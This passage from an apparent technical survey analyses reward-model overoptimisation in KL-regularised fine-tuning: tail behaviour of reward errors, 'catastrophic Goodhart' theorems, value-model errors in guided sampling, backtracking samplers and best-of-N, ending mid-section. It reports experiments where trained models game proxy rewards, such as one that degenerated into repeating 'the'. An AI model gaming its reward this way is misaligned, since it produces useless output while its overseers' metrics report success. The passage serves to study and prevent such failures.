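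The adversary's choice against π̂ gives every response the same reward, β log Z. In the running example at β = 0.05, it lowers the bad group's reward from 1 to 0.501 and raises the reward of ordinary responses from 0.500 to 0.501. The increase is necessary because the constraint allows the adversary to lower some rewards only by raising others.

How much overrating does this cover? A response with base probability p contributes p·exp((r̂ − r′)/β) to the average, and this can't exceed 1. So the adversary can lower its reward by at most

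β log(1/p).

The allowance is larger for rarer responses, and halving β halves it. For the bad group, it is 1.38 at β = 0.1, 0.69 at β = 0.05 and 0.35 at β = 0.025. The actual error is 1, so the allowance is large enough to cover it only when β is above about 0.072.

The true reward need not belong to the set, but adding the constant β log E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)] to it always brings it in. Subtracting that constant again at the end gives a guarantee for π̂:

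E_π̂[r*] ≥ β log E_π_ref[exp(r̂/β)] − β log E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

The first term is the value of the training objective, and the second is what the developer has to deduct for errors. For the running example, the guarantee and the second-order bound come out as follows:

| β | E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)] | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward | KL-regularised regret | Second-order bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
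| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.00013 | 0.00074 |
| 0.05 | 486 | 0.19 | 0.489 | 0.020 | 0.21 |
| 0.0362 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.475 | 3.5 |
| 0.025 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 5.0 |

The base error is 10⁻⁶ in every row. At β = 0.1 both results are rightly reassuring, but at β = 0.025 neither rules out the disaster that occurs. At each temperature, π̂ is robust to every reward in the set, but the set shrinks as β falls, and nothing in the training keeps the true reward inside it.

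The guarantee is too pessimistic between the crossover temperature and about β = 0.072, which is twice as high. This is because the guarantee depends on the size of the error, which is 1, while the temperature at which the rare response takes over depends on the proxy margin, which is 0.5. The gap can be much larger. If the rare response were the harmless one mentioned earlier, with a true reward of −2 and a proxy reward of 0, the guaranteed true reward at β = 0.1 would be −0.12, although the actual one would stay at about 0.5. The exact regret formula avoids this problem by averaging exp(Δ/β) under π* instead of the base distribution, but nobody can compute π*.

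Samples from the base model give no better an estimate of the exponential moment than of the base error. Using the guarantee therefore requires some outside knowledge of how quickly overestimates become rarer as they get larger.

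## Light and heavy tails of the reward error

The right tail of the reward error is the probability P(Δ > t) under the base distribution for large t, and it describes how quickly overestimates become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(a·t)·P(Δ > t) goes to infinity for every a > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The left tail matters much less because the tilt makes underrated responses rarer.

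*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies tails more finely, using the bound P(|Δ| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and θ the shape. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and the tail can be heavy when θ is below 1.

### A finite base error with no tilted distribution

Suppose that P(Δ > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1, and that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The error has a mean of 1.5 and a mean square of 3, so the base error is finite. But the constant Z that normalises the tilt is at least

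E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)] = ∫ 3t⁻⁴·exp(t/β) dt, with t running from 1 to infinity,

and this is infinite at every β, because the exponential eventually outgrows any power of t. Making all the errors a thousand times smaller reduces the base error to 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the integral is still infinite. No tilted distribution exists at any temperature, however accurate the proxy is on average.

Exponential tails are a borderline case. If the error is exponentially distributed with mean 0.1, its exponential moment is finite only for β above 0.1. The mean error under the tilt is 0.2 at β = 0.2 and 1.1 at β = 0.11, and grows without limit as β falls toward 0.1. So even when the error is light-tailed by the definition above, there may be no optimum for small β.

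### High proxy reward at almost no KL

When Z is infinite, the KL-regularised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues explain why in their Theorem 1. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and any M and δ > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below δ.

The proof constructs one. Choose a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. Scale up the probability of all values above t by a common factor, so that they have a total probability of c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. The moved probability sits at values above t, so it adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is

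(c/t)·log((c/t)/P(Δ > t)) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/P(Δ ≤ t)).

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/P(Δ > t)). With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the sum of the two terms levels off at a positive value. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the sum goes to zero.

In the t⁻³ example, errors above 10,000 have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Increasing that probability to 0.001 requires a KL divergence of 0.001·log(10⁹) − 0.001, or about 0.02 nats. This raises the mean proxy reward by at least 10, and by about 15 here because these errors average 15,000. The table gives the KL divergence for other thresholds and tails, with c = 10 throughout.

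| Threshold t | Probability given to errors above t | KL for tail t⁻³ (nats) | KL for tail exp(−t) (nats) | KL for a standard normal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

If the moved probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, for example as t^(−0.8), the mean grows without limit while the KL divergence of the heavy-tailed example still goes to zero.

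A further theorem extends this result to language models. The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the KL divergence between the original and new response distributions equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. A model that generates text token by token can in principle represent any distribution over responses. The resulting policy is hard to recognise. In the third row of the table, someone who reads 100 of its responses has a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones.

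### What the same KL does to the true reward

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base distribution, its mean under the new policy is bounded whenever the KL divergence is bounded, and approaches its base value as the KL divergence goes to zero.

Mroueh gives a bound with explicit constants for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, log E_π_ref[exp(s·(r − E_π_ref[r]))] is at most s²σ²/2 for every s. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives, for every s > 0,

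E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)/s + s·σ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals

√(2σ²·KL(π‖π_ref)).

The same argument applied to −r limits how far the mean can fall. No training algorithm can exceed the bound, and the tilt of a normally distributed reward attains it. For tails between normal and exponential, the bound has an extra term c·KL, where c measures how close to exponential the tail is. With the exponential error of mean 0.1, tilting to a KL of 10 nats from the base distribution raises the mean error by 1.26, and the bound is 1.45. For a normal error with the same standard deviation, the increase and the bound would both be 0.45.

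The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. In the t⁻³ example, the policy at 0.02 nats gains 15 in proxy reward, while a sub-Gaussian true reward can move by at most 0.2σ in either direction. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of high proxy reward and no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

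If the true reward, rather than the error, had the heavy tail and the proxy were accurate, a policy could make large real gains with very little KL divergence from the reference policy, so heavy tails aren't harmful in themselves.

These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect a run with a fixed β to let both the proxy reward and the KL divergence grow, which allows real improvement. They are more worried about runs that adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target, as some implementations do. Once a policy reaches the target, it can still raise the proxy reward by making its rare overrated responses more extreme, and it can stay at the target by giving up quality elsewhere. They argue this informally and don't prove it.

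In one of their experiments, training did find such a policy. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", with a KL target of 0.5. At first the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. Zhang and colleagues instead raised the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which makes the tail much heavier without changing which response scores higher. Under a KL penalty, the rating by a stronger reward model rose at first and later collapsed.

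### Independent normal errors

Light tails can give a much better result. Let the true reward r* and the reward error Δ be independent and normally distributed under the base distribution, with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_X², so the base error is σ_X². The tilt multiplies the base probability by exp(r*/β)·exp(Δ/β), so it acts on r* and Δ separately. It raises the mean true reward to σ_V²/β and the mean error to σ_X²/β, and leaves both variances unchanged. The following values are for σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 0.5.

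| β | Mean true reward | Mean error | Mean squared error under the policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 62.5 |

At β = 0.1, the proxy's accuracy doesn't carry over to the new distribution. Its mean squared error is 26 times the base error, and it overrates the average response by 2.5. Optimising against the proxy still makes the policy ten standard deviations better than the base model.

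The error increases the KL divergence needed to reach a given mean true reward. A policy trained on the true reward at β = 0.25 would have the same mean true reward of 4 but be only 8 nats from the base model. At a fixed KL divergence, the mean true reward is the Mroueh limit for r* multiplied by the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base distribution, which is 0.89 here. With σ_X = 3, the error has nine times the variance of the true reward and the correlation is 0.32, but a policy 10 nats from the base model gains 1.4 standard deviations of true reward.

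Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues generalises this. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the mean true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The factorisation above gives this directly, along with the stronger result that, under independence, the true reward has exactly the same distribution under π̂ as under π*, so ordinary regret against π* is zero. The argument requires finite exponential moments at every β considered, which rules out exponential tails when β is small.

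### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that reward models seem to violate it in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They model optimisation as raising a threshold and keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds it.

If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, even if correlated, a proxy that helps at first keeps helping at every β. Let σ_V² and σ_X² be the variances of the true reward and the error, and let c be their covariance. When σ_V² is larger than σ_X², the mean true reward among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m grows like m·(σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c). Tilting raises the true reward by (σ_V² + c)/β, which is the same fraction of the proxy's gain. This change is negative only if c is below −σ_V², and in that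 case the proxy is already negatively correlated with the true reward on base responses, which a modest number of labels would reveal.

Dependence that shows up mainly in the extremes is more dangerous. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors have light tails. But the highest proxy rewards now come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As β goes to zero, the mean true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives a limit of 0 for a rising threshold, but the calculation gives 1 there too.)

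When the error has heavy tails, its dependence on the true reward can also determine whether optimisation is useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these outcomes the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a heavy-tailed error is independent of a true reward with a sufficiently lighter tail, the mean true reward of outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold returns to its base value as the threshold rises. A very high proxy reward then almost always means a very large error, which carries no information about quality. In their simulations of best-of-N sampling with heavy-tailed errors, the true reward typically peaked at an N of about a hundred to a thousand and then declined.

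Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the mean true reward ends below its base value. The true reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and large errors are more likely when it is small. In one version, the error has the tail t⁻³ used above, and the mean true reward above a threshold m falls roughly like m⁻³, to about 10⁻⁶ at m = 100. Within their family of constructions, a lighter power-law tail makes this decline faster, so tail thickness is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows how the error depends on the true reward.

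### Measurements on real reward models

Because the error is not directly observable, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the proxy reward from two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They argue that a light-tailed proxy reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia-based model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. Random tokens don't represent a base model's output well, so they also had Starling score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. These scores looked approximately normal. The Hill estimator, which estimates a power-law exponent from the largest observations, didn't level off as the number of observations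 varied, which is evidence against a power-law tail.

A sample of 16,000 would miss the bad group in the running example 98% of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own responses, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about 10 nats per token. A policy that gives this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gains only 0.026 in average proxy reward. At the same KL divergence, tilting a normally distributed reward raises its average by 5.2 standard deviations.

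The crossover formula leads to the same conclusion. With a margin of 2.57 and log(1/p) = 1,340, this string would overtake ordinary responses only below β = 0.002. But that calculation considers the string alone, and a large group of strings with similar scores would overtake ordinary responses at a higher β. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

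Both reward models are now old. Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they also report an attack on a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to produce token sequences that this model scores highly, whether or not the sequences make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the right tail of the rewards became much heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. However, those rewards appear to come from policies under training, while the theorems concern the tail under the base distribution. A distribution can also have a heavier tail than a normal distribution without being heavy-tailed.

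*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "light" and "heavy" differently. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum. A light tail in this sense means that top scores are rare, which is when a small β can cause the largest amplification. The paper's estimates for 500 prompts range from light to heavy, so a tail measured on one prompt may not describe another.

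### Finite strings and bounded errors

A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many strings, so any reward model that gives them finite scores has a maximum score. Its errors therefore can't strictly be heavy-tailed, and the tilt exists at every β. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

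Even with a limit on the error, the true reward may improve very little. Suppose that the t⁻³ errors are capped at 10,000 and that the true reward is an independent standard normal variable. The largest errors come to dominate the tilted distribution at a β of about 360. A KL budget of 10 nats allows β to fall to about 370, where the true reward has risen by only 0.003 standard deviations. With a perfect proxy, 10 nats would raise it by 4.5. Lowering β much further would eventually improve the true reward, because the error is independent of it, but that requires a far larger KL budget.

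Bounded errors can also do serious harm at ordinary temperatures. Every error in the running example is 0 or 1, so the tail is very light, yet the bad group takes over at β = 0.0362. The exponential moment of the error is finite at every β in this example, so in practice its size at the β in use matters more than whether it is finite.

The running example also violates independence, since the proxy overrates only responses whose true reward is 0. If the same errors were equally common among good and bad responses, the tilt could not lower the mean true reward at any temperature. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why experiments find overoptimisation with reward models whose tails look light.

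## Value models and step-by-step generation

The tilt assigns probabilities to whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Developers usually handle this by training the model's weights, but they can also leave the base model unchanged and correct its next-token probabilities during generation. This correction requires a value model, which scores unfinished responses. The sampler uses the value model at every token, so small errors can add up over a response.

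### The tilted value function

Take a partial response s and add up the tilted probabilities of all complete responses that begin with it. Each of these is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so the total is π_ref(s)·V(s)/Z, where

V(s) = E_π_ref[exp(r(y)/β) | y begins with s].

This is the tilted value function, the mean of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s. Dividing the total for s followed by a token t by the total for s alone gives the next-token rule

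π(t | s) = π_ref(t | s) · V(s, t)/V(s).

Sampling by this rule with the exact V reproduces the tilted distribution, which is π* if V is defined by the true reward and π̂ if it is defined by the proxy. A perfect value model for a bad proxy therefore produces the same bad policy as perfect training on that proxy would.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* how the value model V reduces the computation needed for sampling. Without V, a sampler can draw whole responses from the base model and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). The computation this takes grows with the largest density ratio of any whole response. With V, only the largest ratio for a single token matters. Even if no token becomes more than twice as likely, a 50-token response can become 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely.

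The regularised value β·log V(s) expresses the same information in units of reward. It is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any way of completing s can reach, and it lies between the mean and the maximum reward of the completions. If one candidate token leads another by m on this value, its odds against the other are multiplied by exp(m/β), just as they are for whole responses when one leads another by m on r.

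### Fitting the value model

Computing V exactly would require averaging over every possible completion. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, developers usually estimate it by regression instead. They draw complete responses from the base model, compute exp(r(y)/β) for each, and use least squares to fit a function that predicts this value from the first part of the response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the best fit is the conditional mean, which is V.

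The difficulty is the scale of the target. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it runs from 1 to exp(10), or about 22,000. Consider three partial responses:

| Partial response | Rewards of its completions | Mean reward | V | β·log V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 in 1% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 221 | 0.54 |
| Safe | always 0.5 | 0.5 | 148 | 0.50 |
| Hopeless | always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

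If the next token leads to either the risky or the safe case, and the base model gives both the same probability, the tilted distribution gives the risky case a probability of 60%. Nearly all of the risky case's value comes from the 1% of completions that succeed. A sample of 100 completions has a 37% chance of containing no successes, and the estimate of V is then 1 instead of 221. Estimating this one value with a standard error of 10% takes about 9,800 completions. A fitted model helps by pooling data from similar partial responses, but its squared loss still depends mostly on the rare completions with very high targets.

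Another problem is that least squares penalizes absolute error, while the next-token rule depends on ratios of values, so relative error matters. An error of 100 is less than half a percent of the highest possible value, but it would raise the value of the hopeless case from 1 to 101. A sampler choosing between the hopeless case and the safe case would then pick the hopeless one 41% of the time instead of 0.7%.

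Rohatgi and colleagues allow any nonnegative weight in place of exp(r/β). In their extreme example, the weight is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for all others. The target is then the base model conditioned on an acceptable response, and V is the chance that a completion will be acceptable. Suppose each response has 64 tokens, the base model picks each token from two equally likely options, and exactly one response is acceptable. A value model that gives 0 for the first 32 tokens and is exact afterwards has an absolute error of at most 2⁻³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a sampler would need billions of attempts to reach a partial response with a nonzero estimate.

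Fitting the plain reward r is much more stable because its targets stay between 0 and 1. But the fit converges to the mean reward of the completions, which is the wrong quantity unless β is large. A sampler that used the mean rewards in the table in place of β·log V would favour the safe case over the risky one by 134 to 1, while the correct odds slightly favour the risky one.

Fitting β·log V directly would measure errors relative to the size of V. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in this quantity changes V by about 10%, whether V is 1 or 22,000. But a sampled completion doesn't provide a suitable target, because β·log(exp(r/β)) is just r, and ordinary regression on r converges to the mean reward again. Rohatgi and colleagues say it is not evident that any regression procedure guarantees a small squared error in β·log V.

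### How small errors build up

Even a small relative error at every partial response can be harmful when responses are long. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model chooses each of H tokens uniformly from a, b and c, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The exact value of a partial response with h tokens is (2/3)^(H−h) if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. The target distribution therefore chooses a and b equally often. The value model in the example is too high by a factor of 1 + δ whenever the latest token is a, and exact otherwise.

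The sampler then chooses a with probability (1 + δ)/(2 + δ) instead of 1/2, an increase of about δ/4. Over H tokens, the expected number of a's rises by about δH/4. The standard deviation of this number is about √H/2, so the shift is about δ√H/2 standard deviations. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, therefore grows like δ√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

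| Number of tokens | Expected number of a's, target | Expected number of a's, sampler with δ = 0.1 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

To keep the distance fixed, δ has to shrink like 1/√H. The sampler's probability for an acceptable response is proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the number of a's. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, a response of all a's is about 10⁴¹ times as likely as one of all b's, even though the target makes them equally likely and no single value is wrong by more than 10%.

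In the other example, the base model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/H. Then exp(r/β) is exp(number of 1s), so each 1 multiplies a response's weight by 2.718. The exact sampler chooses 1 with probability 0.731 at every step. Suppose the value model runs one step late, so that its estimate for a partial response is the exact value of that response without its last token. This estimate is never off by more than a factor of 1.86.

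All candidates for the next token now get the same estimate, because they differ only in the token that the estimate ignores. The sampler therefore samples from the base model, and its mean reward is 0.5 instead of 0.731. Its KL-regularised regret is 0.12 at every length, and its KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token. The value model's estimate reflects a token only after the sampler has committed to it.

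Rohatgi and colleagues built an experiment in which such a delay could arise from training. At some positions, the value model had to work out whether a sum of earlier tokens was odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. The next token revealed the answer. The trained networks became accurate at the easy positions well before the hard ones.

### When errors don't compound

Both examples break a consistency condition that every exact value model satisfies:

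V̂(s) = Σ π_ref(t | s)·V̂(s, t), summed over the possible next tokens t.

In the *a*-*b*-*c* example, the value model scores a partial response higher when it ends in *a*, then removes the increase once another token follows. The sampler renormalises at each step, so the increase applies again for every *a*.

If the consistency condition holds everywhere, V̂ is the exact value model for another reward, β·log V̂(y) on complete responses, and sampling token by token gives the exact tilt for that reward. If V̂ is also within a factor κ of the true value on every complete response, the sampler's KL divergence from the target is at most 2 log κ, regardless of length. Without consistency, the same argument gives a bound of 2 log κ per token. For κ = 1.1 and a 1,000-token response, the bound is 0.19 nats with consistency and 190 nats without it.

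Any language model π defines a consistent value model through the ratio π(s)/π_ref(s). A policy produced by ordinary training is therefore the exact tilt for some reward, even if training went badly, so the bounds for whole responses apply to it. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in earlier experiments, value models defined by such ratios seemed to guide individual tokens better than separately fitted ones. They add that the ratio form may be harder to learn.

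### Sampling with backtracking

A separately fitted value model can still work if the sampler may delete tokens. The method of Rohatgi and colleagues, called VGB, extends a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for problems in approximate counting. It treats partial responses as the nodes of a tree and starts at the empty response. At a partial response s, it gives these weights to the possible moves:

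- adding the token t has weight π_ref(t | s)·V̂(s, t);
- deleting the last token has weight V̂(s).

The walk stays where it is with probability 1/2, and otherwise picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. The version with the strongest guarantee stops after a fixed number of steps and restarts if it has not ended on a complete response.

The delayed example shows how deletion repairs errors. When the walk moves, it deletes the last token with probability 0.65 if that token was a 0 and 0.41 if it was a 1, so the late information about each token affects whether the walk keeps it.

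The walk reaches the right distribution because its weights become symmetric when every weight at s is multiplied by π_ref(s). The move from s to (s, t) and the move back then both have weight π_ref(s, t)·V̂(s, t). In a walk with symmetric weights, the long-run probability of a node is proportional to the sum of the weights on its connections. A complete response y has only one connection, with weight π_ref(y)·V̂(y). If the sampler uses the exact exp(r(y)/β) as V̂(y) for complete responses, their long-run probabilities are proportional to the tilted distribution. Errors in the estimates for unfinished responses affect how long the walk takes but don't change these long-run proportions.

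The main theorem assumes exact scores for complete responses and estimates within a factor of 1 + δ for all unfinished ones. The walk then needs on the order of H²·(1 + δ)⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its distribution over complete responses as close to the target as desired. Each run ends on a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + δ)H), so repeating runs until one does takes on the order of H³ steps in total, which a small modification lowers to H². Estimates that are wrong by a factor of 2 raise the bound on the length of a run 16-fold but add no lasting bias. Sampling token by token takes only H steps, but errors in the estimates can bias the final distribution.

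"Exact" here means exact with respect to the reward used in the tilt, which may itself be a proxy. Backtracking corrects errors in the value model but not in the reward model.

### Average errors in the value model

A fitted value model is rarely guaranteed to be accurate on every partial response. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result that assumes only that the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂, taken over partial responses from the target distribution, are at most 1 + δ at every length. It doesn't require exact scores for complete responses. The bound on the number of steps rises to order H⁵. For any q, the sampler gives every response at least q/(48H(1 + δ)²) times its target probability, except for a set of responses whose total target probability is at most q. Good responses are therefore sampled at a reasonable rate, but the whole distribution may not be close to the target.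 Someone who can score complete responses can then sample repeatedly and keep the best.

The averages have to be taken under the target, but the training data come from the base model. In another 64-token construction, responses from the target always start with 32 zeros, and responses from the base model almost never do. The average relative error under the base distribution is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the value model gives no information about a response that has about half of the target's probability. As with the bad group, an average over base samples hides an error on exactly the responses that the tilt selects.

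A small mean squared error in β·log V isn't enough either, even if it is small under both distributions. Here the target begins with the token 0 half the time and then nearly always continues with one secret string. The base model begins with 0 with a probability of only H⁻⁴. After a first token of 0, the value model gives every continuation the value that the secret string deserves. For 100 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 10⁻⁸ under the base model and 10⁻⁶ under the target. The base model and value model reveal nothing about the string, so for any sampler that relies on them alone there is a string that it produces with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹. (The construction needs a very small β, about 0.0003.)

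Bounding the absolute error can be enough if the bound is small relative to Z, the value of the empty response. If every estimate is within δ·Z of the true value, adding δ·Z to each one satisfies the averaged condition with 2δ in place of δ. No estimate is then below the true value, but computing the amount to add requires knowing Z for the prompt.

### Results with trained value models

Rohatgi and colleagues tested the method on strings of balanced round and square brackets. They trained a small language model on strings in which round brackets were uncommon, then had it complete a string whose first 16 brackets were round. They fitted the value model to 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 samples with each method.

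| Method | Correct completions | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token by token with the value model | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Backtracking | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| Backtracking with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Backtracking removes most of the mistakes of token-by-token sampling but takes 23 times as many steps. Picking the best of eight candidates takes less computation and is slightly more accurate, but it keeps returning the same few answers, so it is a poor way to sample from a distribution. The momentum variant makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. It looks best in this table, but in a further comparison its distribution was no closer to the target than token-by-token sampling's.

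That comparison used 12 unusual beginnings and exact scores for complete responses. The measure was the error in how often an opening bracket appeared at each position. Plain backtracking had a lower error than token-by-token sampling on all 12 beginnings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. On 10 of them, it also took fewer steps than drawing whole responses from the base model until one was correct.

The theorems don't cover the version tested in these experiments, which stopped the walk at the first complete response. Stopping there saves time but can bias the result. The tasks were also small. The most realistic task with a trained value model was writing test cases for a Python function with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On that task, backtracking reproduced the distribution of test-case lengths better and was about equal on the other two measures.

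### Value models for diffusion

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, so a noisy image takes the place of the partial response. Lu proves that the exact tilt again multiplies the base probability of each denoising step by the value of the new state divided by the value of the current one. Here, a state's value is the mean of exp(r/β) over the clean images that could follow from it.

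*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes a way to build a value model for this setting with little compute. The method joins the early layers of an image generator, which can process noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model built for clean ones. Training adds noise to a clean image and uses least squares to fit the joined model's output to the original reward model's score for the clean image. One such model took about 10 hours to train on a single GPU.

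The training target is the plain reward, not exp(r/β), because this made training more stable. The fit therefore converges to the mean reward. By the paper's expansion, the regularised value exceeds this mean by about Var(r)/(2β), where the variance is over the clean images that could follow. (The paper absorbs β into the scale of the reward.) This gap does harm only when it differs between the states being compared, which happens when some have more uncertain outcomes than others, as in the choice between the risky and the safe case.

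The gap is largest at high noise, when the final output is still mostly undecided. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) measured the remaining variance in the reward for a diffusion model that generates molecules, with a reward of 1 for stable molecules and 0 for unstable ones. The variance was 0.134 at full noise, 0.131 halfway through and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. At β = 1, the approximate gap at full noise is only 0.07. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.67, too large for the approximation to be reliable.

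The stitched model's predictions also get less accurate as noise increases. HPSv3, a reward model for human preferences between images, picked the preferred image in 85.5% of pairs on one benchmark. Its stitched version did so in 84.5% of pairs at a noise level of 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.9. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a very noisy image contains little information about the clean one.

The model can still be useful for steering. One experiment denoised four images in parallel and repeatedly copied the more promising ones. The usual method, which scores a one-step guess at the clean image, reached 0.62 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts. Scoring with a stitched model instead, and also using it to choose among several candidates at certain steps, raised the result to 0.69.

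Lu explains how a sampler can correct for errors in an approximate value model by running many samples in parallel and reweighting them. At each step, a sample's weight is the average estimated value after one base-model step divided by the value estimated for the current state. These weights measure how inconsistent the value model is from one step to the next, and all equal 1 if it is exact. With exact scores for the finished images, the reweighted samples converge to the tilted distribution as their number grows. A poor value model makes the weights very uneven, so the correction needs many more samples.

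## What overoptimisation experiments show

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, and needs neither training nor a value model. It draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It is convenient for experiments because researchers can use a single pool of scored responses to estimate the effect of every N up to the size of the pool.

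A response can win only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. So no density ratio exceeds N. If no two responses tie, the winner's quantile u in the base distribution of proxy rewards has density N·u^(N−1), which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N and C = N²/(2N − 1).

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this KL value is an upper bound, although experimenters usually report it as exact. The gap can be large when many responses tie, as in the running example. At N = 10,000, best-of-N returns a bad response 1% of the time. The formula gives a KL of 8.2 nats, but the true value is 0.08.

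Unlike the tilt, best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so the bad group reaches 50% at N ≈ 693,000 whatever its margin over the ordinary responses. A group a million times rarer would need an N a million times larger, but under the tilt its crossover temperature would only halve. The compute needed to draw samples therefore gives some protection against very rare errors.

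Since C is at most N, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the mean absolute error under best-of-N to ε√N. A proxy can come close to this limit for any given N. Suppose it ranks a group of responses with total base probability 1/N just above all others, and overrates only that group, by ε√N. The base mean squared error is then (1/N)·ε²N = ε², and the N draws include a member of the group at least 63% of the time. With ε = 0.001 and N = 10,000, the proxy overrates one response in 10,000 by 0.1, and the mean error under best-of-N is 0.063.

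### The best choice of N

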